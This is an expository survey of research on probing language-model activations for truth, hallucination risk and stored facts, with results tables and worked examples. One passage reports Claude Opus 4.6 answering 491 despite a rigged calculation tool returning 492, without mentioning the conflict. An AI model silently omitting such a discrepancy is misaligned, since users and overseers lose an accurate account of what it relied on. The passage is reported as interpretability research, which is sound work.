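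Training on next-token prediction can produce a truth direction, so finding one is not evidence against describing a model as a next-token predictor. The direction would depend on stored facts, since the toy model could detect a false statement only after memorising the true one. It would also follow whatever the training text treats as true. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and say they can't distinguish truth from common belief.

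Later research has found more than one such direction. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed that at least two dimensions are needed to handle both plain and negated statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some directions apply across many subjects and others only within one.

### Whether the model's own answer is correct

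Detecting hallucinations requires a probe that works on text the model writes itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested such probes on two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using ten datasets. The models wrote free-form answers, and the probes predicted whether each answer was right. A probe's performance depended heavily on which token's activations it read.

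Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the answer itself, whereas earlier studies had mostly used the activation at the end of the question or the end of the response. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue for several sentences, but only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find the words that give the answer automatically.

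The results below are for trivia questions. The last two rows use no probe. One is based on the lowest score the model gave to any token of the answer, and the other on asking the model whether its answer is true.

| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct, AUROC | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
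| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Asking the model about its answer | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Across nearly all the datasets and models, the signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model generated its response, and peaked at the answer. At that point, the activation can reflect both the question and the specific answer, which the model had not yet generated when the question ended. Probes worked best on layers in the middle or later part of the model, where the tracing studies also found that attention carries a retrieved attribute forward.

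Methods without a probe also improved when they used only the answer tokens. For Mistral, the lowest token score had an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole response and 0.75 over the answer alone. The probe's AUROC was higher than that of this much simpler method by 0.10 for Mistral but only 0.04 for Llama, so most of what the probe detects on trivia questions may already be visible in the model's probabilities.

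Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much the information in activations overlaps with output signals. They combined many output signals into one detector, then added activations. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. A probe can therefore be accurate on its own and still add little to a detector that already uses output signals.

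Orgad and colleagues counted every kind of error as a hallucination, including mistakes in arithmetic and in working out whom a pronoun refers to. Probes detected these mistakes well too, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95 when they read activations at the answer. But a probe trained on one kind of task often failed on another, so a single internal marker of "correct" is unlikely.

### Whether the model will answer correctly

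The result at the end of the question is surprising because the model hasn't written an answer yet. A probe at this point can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) explicitly trains its probe to predict the probability of a wrong answer, rather than whether a particular answer is correct.

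Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave the model a prompt that named a subject but contained no question, such as "This document describes Napoleon". They averaged the activations at the last token of the name over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. A model adds many attributes of a subject to these activations before it needs any of them. From the averaged activations, a simple probe predicted what share of questions about the subject the model would answer correctly.

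The study covered 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each, and models from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. For new subjects, the correlation between the predicted and actual shares ranged from 0.58 to 0.68 across models. Predictions from the subject's Wikipedia page views had a correlation of at most 0.32, so the probe wasn't just detecting fame. A similar probe predicted the accuracy of whole biographies, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77.

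When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on the Wikipedia articles of certain subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose, while scores for others tended to fall. The fall fits the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, in which learning new facts damaged old ones. Gottesman and Geva's result is better evidence than a correlation alone, because the names stayed the same and only the model's training changed. But the probe gives one score per subject, so it can't show which attributes of Napoleon, for example, the model has stored.

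Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, applied the idea to 15 kinds of task, including summarising and translation. A non-linear probe of activations at the last token of each request predicted whether Llama 2 7B would respond well, with an average accuracy of 84%. When asked directly whether it could answer accurately, the model almost always answered yes. The probe for question answering was only 65% accurate on translation, and the probe for translation was 37.5% accurate on question answering.

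In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues tested six larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the difference of means described above, with one mean for questions the model went on to answer correctly and one for questions it got wrong. They learned the direction from trivia questions and tested it on five other question sets.

For comparison, they trained a second predictor on numerical summaries of the questions' text from a separate OpenAI model. This predictor could learn that some questions are hard, but it had no access to the activations of the model that would answer them. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

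| Test questions | Direction in activations | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

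On trivia, the text-only predictor did better than the direction in the activations for five of the six models. A probe that does well on new questions of the same kind may therefore rely partly on how hard the questions are for any model. Outside trivia, the direction usually did better, which suggests that it also reflects something specific to the model. On city questions, it had a higher AUROC than the text-only predictor for every model.

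The direction found on trivia transferred well to sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but hardly at all to word problems, where the answer depends on intermediate steps that the model may not have completed by the end of the question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found the same limit in probes that classify statements as true or false. Truth directions were reliable mainly for factual recall and failed when judging a statement required calculating and storing intermediate results.

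The direction in the trivia experiment may reflect confidence more than correctness. Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer, and these questions had lower scores than those the models answered incorrectly. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring wrong answers were often close, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for the writer A. A. Milne. In such cases the model may have stored something about the person but not the exact year.

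### What the answer is

A correctness score does not show what the answer is. A probe can predict the answer if researchers train it to choose from a list of options, such as ten countries. The logit lens needs no list but returns only single tokens. Some researchers have therefore used a second language model, called a verbalizer, to describe an activation in ordinary language.

One such method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation from the first model into a verbalizer prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the verbalizer finishes the sentence. Another, latent interpretation tuning, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

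Anthropic developed a version that learns without correct descriptions, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into a text, and another model, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

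‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. A text that leaves out important information makes reconstruction harder, so V gets a lower reward for it. Both models start as copies of the model under study. Without preparation, V produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. After full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in activations, compared with 30 to 40% after the preparation.

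In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method for tracing the computation supported this by finding features for "ends with 91" at the original problem, before Claude had written an answer.

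The researchers could also alter the model's behaviour by editing a description. Claude was writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, which it normally ended with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through R, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. When the change was strong enough, the line no longer ended with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intended change worked only about half the time.

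The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common and didn't become rarer during training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text, so it is unknown how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's internal processing.

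A verbalizer could also supply a stored fact that the model hasn't yet retrieved. For example, if an activation contains "France" and "capital" but not "Paris", a verbalizer that knows French geography could write "Paris" anyway. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025) tested whether this happens with Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning.

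Llama 3.1 8B first received the original text instead of the activations, along with questions about facts such as a country's currency. It answered 64% of them correctly. The trained verbalizer, which had the activations, also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. A high score on such questions is therefore no evidence that the verbalizer has read a fact from the activations.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on invented people with invented attributes, which the verbalizer had never encountered. Both methods then scored zero, even after the researchers trained the verbalizer on facts of the same kind. The activations contained at least some of the information, since a linear probe chose the right attribute from about ten options 25% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When the invented attributes conflicted with what the names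 suggested, the verbalizers' answers fitted the names better than the facts the model had learned.

This study predates Anthropic's method and didn't test it. The reconstructor, R, provides some protection, since a description unrelated to the activation would do little to help recover it. But V and R start as copies of the same model, so they share its knowledge. If V adds "Paris" to a description of an activation that contains only "France" and "capital", R may reconstruct the activation just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, removing true claims about the text harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

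## Facts a model holds but fails to state

A model can give the same wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact and failed to produce it. Some researchers try to tell these failures apart by comparing the model's answers with what a probe can read from its activations. Others use only the model's outputs and check whether a fact missing under one prompt appears under another.

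### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For one question, let A be the set of correct answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and let B be a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method S gives every answer a number, and

K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (|A| × |B|),

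where each pair consists of one correct answer a and one wrong answer b. K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one. It resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a method can't raise its K by noticing that some questions are easier than others.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

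In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The model's answers and the correct answer from the dataset gave two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Model's own verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
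| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Output probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The model's own verdict on an answer was measured as the probability that it would call the answer correct when shown it. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but all its scores are below 0.5, so it would have rejected both correct answers if used as a true-or-false classifier. A crude rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also get 8/8, so the example is more useful for illustrating the measure than as evidence of hidden knowledge.

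The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. Another language model graded the answers. For 64% of questions, the dataset's own answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

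The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and relation. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score was always the model's own verdict, so even without a probe, these models judged answers better than they produced them.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no sample be correct in any wording and that the answer's output probability be below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

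Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers also improved accuracy. Taking the most probable token at each step, a common way to generate text, gave 21.2% accuracy. The probe's choice raised this to 23.7%, though choosing the sampled answer with the highest output probability already gave 22.3%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the dataset's answer. Most of the possible gain was lost because the model didn't generate the answers that the probe would have picked.

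Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, rising from 22.7% to 23.7%. K averages over all pairs of correct and wrong answers, including many in which the model would rarely give the wrong answer. A large gap in K therefore doesn't mean that a better way of choosing answers would correct many errors.

### What labels and thresholds can explain

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to 2,000 questions, but the three external scores they tested used no labels. Some of the gap could therefore come from the labels rather than from the activations. The definition requires comparison with every possible external score, including a classifier trained on the same labels but limited to output probabilities.

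The probe could have learned from its labels to recognise the dataset's style of naming. Every correct answer in its training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers came from random sampling. The answers the researchers later added to the candidates also had the dataset's wording. The comparison among sampled answers avoids this problem, and in that comparison the probe beat output probability by only 1.4 percentage points.

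The probe probably didn't learn many facts from its labels, because the researchers kept the test questions out of its training data and halving the training set hardly changed its performance. It also can't have learned only which answers the model finds likely, because it sometimes gave the top rank to an answer the model had never produced.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. They could also do so without any labels for the statistic being estimated, by learning from labels for other statistics. This weakens the objection that the labels supply the information, but doesn't remove it. Regions with high incomes tend to differ from others in many ways, so labels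 for one economic statistic can carry information about another.

Sometimes the labels used to train a probe only correct a single number, the model's cut-off for answering "yes". In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" to all 1,200. A linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also distinguished them, with an AUROC of 0.887 and no training. This difference was generally larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for invalid ones too, which is why the model always answered "yes". Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

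The probe's advantage over this output score fell from 0.076 to 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That conclusion is too broad to cover the results on K. K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cut-off doesn't change. Villuri and colleagues also put the premises in the prompt, so the models had no stored facts to retrieve. The experiment does show that a probe should be compared with the model's output scores, as Gekhman and colleagues did, rather than with its written answers.

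### Encoded facts that models can't recall

Outside researchers can't access the activations of the best-known commercial models, so in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used prompts alone to look for facts that models hold but don't state. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions or prompts for each.

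To test whether a model has encoded a fact, researchers gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue. In a second version, a question about the fact replaced the last sentence. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets more than half of its gradable responses right in either version. Neither version allowed the model to reason in writing first, because it might then work out the answer from other facts.

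The model counts as knowing the fact only if it correctly answers four questions without the article's text. Two ask for the item that comes later in the text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues collected eight responses to every prompt from each of 13 models, with and without written reasoning, which they call thinking.

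Frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11 to 12% with thinking. By this measure, most of their errors were on facts they had encoded.

Smaller models were more likely to lack a fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model neither encoded nor could recall fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, failures to recall encoded facts made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Storage of facts seems to improve more with size than the ability to recall them.

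The criteria for encoding and knowing a fact differ in strictness as well as in context. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four others. Suppose a model passed each of the six tests for 90% of facts, with independent errors. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as encoded and only 0.9⁴ = 66% as known. Real errors on similar questions are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. GPT-5 also recalled only 82.9% of encoded facts when the researchers counted just the direct questions. The gap is therefore real, but requiring the model to pass all four tests widens it.

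### Rare facts

Models are usually worse at rare facts than at popular ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues found that most of this difference appeared in recall rather than in encoding, although researchers have often assumed that models don't store rare facts. They compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their sample with facts from the least viewed fifth. The model encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without thinking.

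Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct measure, counting how often an entity's name occurs in the public training text of OLMo 2. On questions with four options, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.6% for entities named exactly once and 86.5% for frequent ones. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% and 92.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models seem to retain some usable information from a single mention, although the count misses mentions under other names and some options may be easy to rule out.

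Ye and colleagues' main evidence that the smaller model held more than it stated is that the probe scored 84% for rare entities, while the model answered 54% of questions correctly. They acknowledge that these percentages measure different things. The probe also scored about the same for frequent entities (82%). In the largest model, it scored lower for frequent entities than for rare ones (72% against 84%), although the model answered questions about frequent entities far better. The probe score therefore doesn't track how well the model has stored a fact.

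A simpler result from the same study is more convincing. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on rare entities from 53.6% to 63.3%. The same examples raised its accuracy on events after its training text ended by less than four points. The examples couldn't supply missing facts, so they presumably helped the model use facts it had already stored. But the improvement on rare entities disappeared in the 32-billion-parameter model.

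### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues coined the term "reversal curse" for models' frequent failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". It affects even models trained on vast amounts of ordinary text. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when questions followed the order of the original text and 74% when they reversed it.

The reversal curse disappeared in multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and that the curse is a failure of recall.

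Another explanation fits the tracing experiments, in which retrieval usually starts at the subject. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from that name, retrieve "Boardwalk" in the original direction and match it with the question. It could then pick the right option without a stored link from the club to the band. The multiple-choice result shows that the stored fact can help with a reverse question, but not that the model stored it in both directions.

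In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording a question while keeping its direction. Earlier models such as BERT were very sensitive to wording. Newer models are still sensitive to it when the prompt contradicts what they have stored, as in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments on false capitals. Calderon and colleagues' questions contained no false statements, and each had been strictly checked to have only one answer.

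### Whether completing a passage shows knowledge

A model that continues a Wikipedia article correctly might only be reproducing memorized text. The 95 to 98% would then measure how many strings the model can reproduce, and its failure to answer questions about them would hardly be surprising. Calderon and colleagues accept part of this point. They call their test "encoding-via-memorization" and treat reproducing a fact in its original context as evidence of storage, not of knowledge.

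Reciting text and answering factual questions seem to rely partly on different weights, since Merullo and colleagues' edit removed most recitation but left most factual answers intact. A model that can recite an article therefore may not store the article's facts in a form it can use to answer other prompts.

The context also narrows the answer. A hundred words about Oasis, Manchester and the early 1990s make some clubs much more likely than others, so a model can continue the text correctly by combining a weak memory with a good guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid this by selecting answers that are hard to guess from the text.

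But completing the passage predicts more than the ability to recite it. In models trained for reasoning, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The model was given an ordinary question without the article, so it must have been able to reach many of the encoded facts without seeing the article's text. Familiarity may explain part of this difference, since facts that appear in many places are easier both to complete and to work out.

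Completing a passage that states a fact is therefore better evidence that a model stores the fact than a wrong answer is that it doesn't. Under the definitions that Fierro and colleagues collected, completing the passage would still usually not count as knowing the fact, because the model may be unable to use it outside that passage.

### Recognition comes before recall

All the results so far depend on the difference between producing an answer and recognising one. In the study of hidden knowledge, the model's own verdict on an answer was a better guide to correctness than its output probability, and the reversal curse disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. The probe also reads activations after a candidate answer, such as "Volvo Buses", has been added to the text, so it benefits from whatever the model does when it processes that answer.

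In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this difference, the generation-verification gap, develops during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each fact. They then trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. At each stage of training, they asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali cures it, and whether a wrong substance cures it. None of these questions appeared in training.

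In every model, verification improved before generation. For a time, each model accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at rates well above chance, but almost never produced the right answer itself. The gap closed with more training in most models, but Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest, still had it at the end. Training loss fell steadily throughout and did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

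A softmax calculation shows why a model can need more training to produce an answer than to recognise it. Suppose training has raised the score of "Hoibalbali" three points above each of 999 other possible cures. In a choice between it and one other cure, its probability would be about 95%, since *e*³ is roughly 20. In an open question, where it competes with all 999, the same three-point lead would give it a probability of only 20/(20 + 999), or about 2%.

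The generation-verification gap can therefore occur without a separate store of knowledge that the model can't use when generating answers. This explanation applies less to K, because K compares answers in pairs for both kinds of score. In the example, "Hoibalbali" would have a higher output probability than every competing answer, so K would be 1 no matter how rarely the model gave that answer.

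Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, as recall had in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. This suggests that a model's weights still store some of the facts it appears to forget in this way, strongly enough for it to recognise them but too weakly for it to produce them.

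The models also often retained old answers after an update. When the researchers rewrote all ten sentences to name a different cure, the models soon gave the new cure instead of the old one. But when asked about each cure in turn, they often confirmed both. The new sentences never included a statement that the old answer was wrong, and ordinary text seldom includes one either. For example, an article that names a new prime minister doesn't usually include a statement that the previous one no longer holds the office.

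Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about American share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models were better at verifying answers than generating them for events with moderate coverage, and did both well for recent or heavily covered events. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, GPT-5.4 would accept only the correct score in about 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases when asked about both. It would accept both in about 10% and neither in about 18%.

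Weekly music charts provided a natural version of the update experiment. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position in a neighbouring week than if it was another song from the top ten. The competing answers had all been true at some time, and the models had trouble matching them to the right dates.

### Why reasoning helps a model recall

Written reasoning helps with arithmetic by letting a model store intermediate results, but it is less clear why it should help with a question such as where a band first played. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on two sets of factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. It sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning increased this share for all three models on both sets,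 and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on the difficult SimpleQA questions. Questions that required several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

Reasoning helps a model recall facts partly because each token it writes adds another pass through its layers. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then scored 26.2% on SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning and 27.9% with its real reasoning. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, products and books, it scored 55.4%, compared with 45.7% and 56.9%.

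A single "Let me think." helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA, adding more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became harmful. No amount of filler fully matched real reasoning when success was counted over many attempts.

The content of the reasoning also helps. *Thinking to Recall* tested this by extracting the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning and removing any statement that gave away the answer. The remaining facts were then supplied with the question, with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length, an effect the paper calls factual priming.

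For one question, Gemini had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". While reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the prompt supplied the first nine kings, it also answered correctly without reasoning. When the prompt contained filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

The list turns a question about a number into something much closer to sentence completion, because a text that names nine kings in order is likely to continue with the tenth. Priming may help in other cases for the same reason. If models recall a fact best in a context like the one in which they learned it, as Calderon and colleagues' results suggest, then reasoning can help because the model writes part of that context. This would also explain why thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall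 of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and it reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Training can make models better at recalling facts through reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that GPT-OSS-20B answered 45.2% of trivia questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. They then used reinforcement learning on other trivia questions, adjusting the model's weights to make outputs with correct answers more likely, and accuracy rose to 70.0%. Accuracy also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions that people had typed into Google, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA.

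The reasoning didn't look much better after this training. It was slightly longer, and the trained model often stated the correct answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that any reasoning that brings out a stored fact is useful for recall, whether or not a person would find it logical. The larger improvement on trivia may also come partly from better guessing about the kinds of answers that trivia questions have.

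Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often commercial models produced the right share price, score or lottery number. However, they varied the amount of reasoning, whereas the studies that found a benefit mostly compared reasoning with none, and a little reasoning may be enough to get the benefit. They also tested mostly isolated numbers, which are harder to recall through related facts. Listing the first nine kings of Nepal can help a model recall the tenth, but remembering who played in a basketball game does little to suggest the final score.

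Recalling related facts is risky because the model may invent them. *Thinking to Recall* used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false intermediate facts were still less likely to reach a correct answer, but the difference appeared smaller. This comparison can't fully establish that the false facts caused the errors, since an attempt that starts from a weak memory may get both the intermediate facts and the answer wrong.

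Keeping only the attempts that mentioned facts and got all of them right would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The model produced these attempts from its own weights, but the researchers needed web search to identify them.

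## What a successful probe does and does not show

A high AUROC shows that something in the activations varies with correctness. This could be a record of whether the answer is true, but it could also be the difficulty of the question, the model's confidence or how well known the subject is. Activations reflect these as well, and they all vary with correctness. A probe trained on right and wrong answers will use whichever of these signals best predicts the labels.

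### Difficulty and surface features

A flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations but with arbitrary labels, for example by tossing a coin to assign each word to one of two groups. Suppose a probe separates nouns from verbs with 97% accuracy and separates the arbitrary groups with 90% accuracy. This kind of probe can evidently learn almost any labelling, so the 97% is weak evidence that the model itself distinguishes nouns from verbs. It would be much better evidence if accuracy on the arbitrary groups were only 55%.

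Control tasks can't rule out that a probe is detecting a real pattern unrelated to truth, such as how hard the questions are. For this reason, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their direction in the activations with a text-only predictor. On trivia, the text-only predictor usually did better.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with predictors based on the prompt. The models answered the three categories of question with 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% accuracy, so the category alone was a good guide to whether an answer would be right. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prompt-based predictor over all the questions, but 2.5 points less accurately on questions about obscure subjects. Results varied by 3 to 6 points from one part of the data to another, so neither difference is good evidence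 that one predictor is better.

The same paper explains why a probe may be better at predicting refusals than correct answers. The model itself produces a refusal, so its activations must contain whatever leads to it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may not represent the answer's correctness at all.

The text of an answer can also show whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues asked small models to write the conclusion of a logical argument. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the written text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the activations. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot the errors without a probe.

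The grading method can make this problem worse. If a program marks an answer correct when it contains enough keywords, longer answers are more likely to pass, and any activation that correlates with length will seem to predict correctness. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, strict grading by two language models reduced the share of answers marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

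### Probes of other models

If a probe detects something specific to one model, such as whether that model has retrieved a fact, it should do better than a probe trained on another model's activations for the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained one probe to predict whether Llama would answer correctly from Llama's activations at the end of the question, and others to predict the same thing from Qwen's and Gemma's activations, using Llama's results as the labels. They call a signal privileged knowledge if it is available only from the answering model's activations.

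Over the full set of factual questions, the probes showed little sign of privileged knowledge. Probes of Llama's and Qwen's own activations predicted those models' success no better than the best probe of another model's activations. Gemma's own probe had a small advantage, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best for predicting the other models' success, so the advantage may simply come from representing questions better.

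This comparison could hide privileged knowledge, however, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A signal in Gemma's activations that Gemma will answer correctly is therefore also a good sign that Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by testing the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not.

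On the questions that divide the models, the model's own probe did better in all nine factual comparisons but had no advantage in mathematics. Its average factual advantage was about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. In a further test that included a larger Qwen model, Gemma's own probe had an advantage of 0.034 on trivia, or 6.8% of that distance. These figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for its best rival, averaged over the layers. At the best layer, the AUROCs were about 0.56 and 0.48. The activations therefore contain model-specific information about factual recall, but on these questions it predicts success only slightly better than chance.

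The test may also exaggerate the advantage. A probe of Gemma's activations may have learned to predict Llama's success from signs of Gemma's. On questions where the two models' results differ, those signs always give the wrong prediction, so the probe loses accuracy even if Llama's own activations add nothing. But this could happen only if Gemma's activations contained information specific to Gemma, so the result still supports the existence of privileged knowledge. The test also found no advantage in mathematics, which suggests that selecting such questions doesn't automatically produce one.

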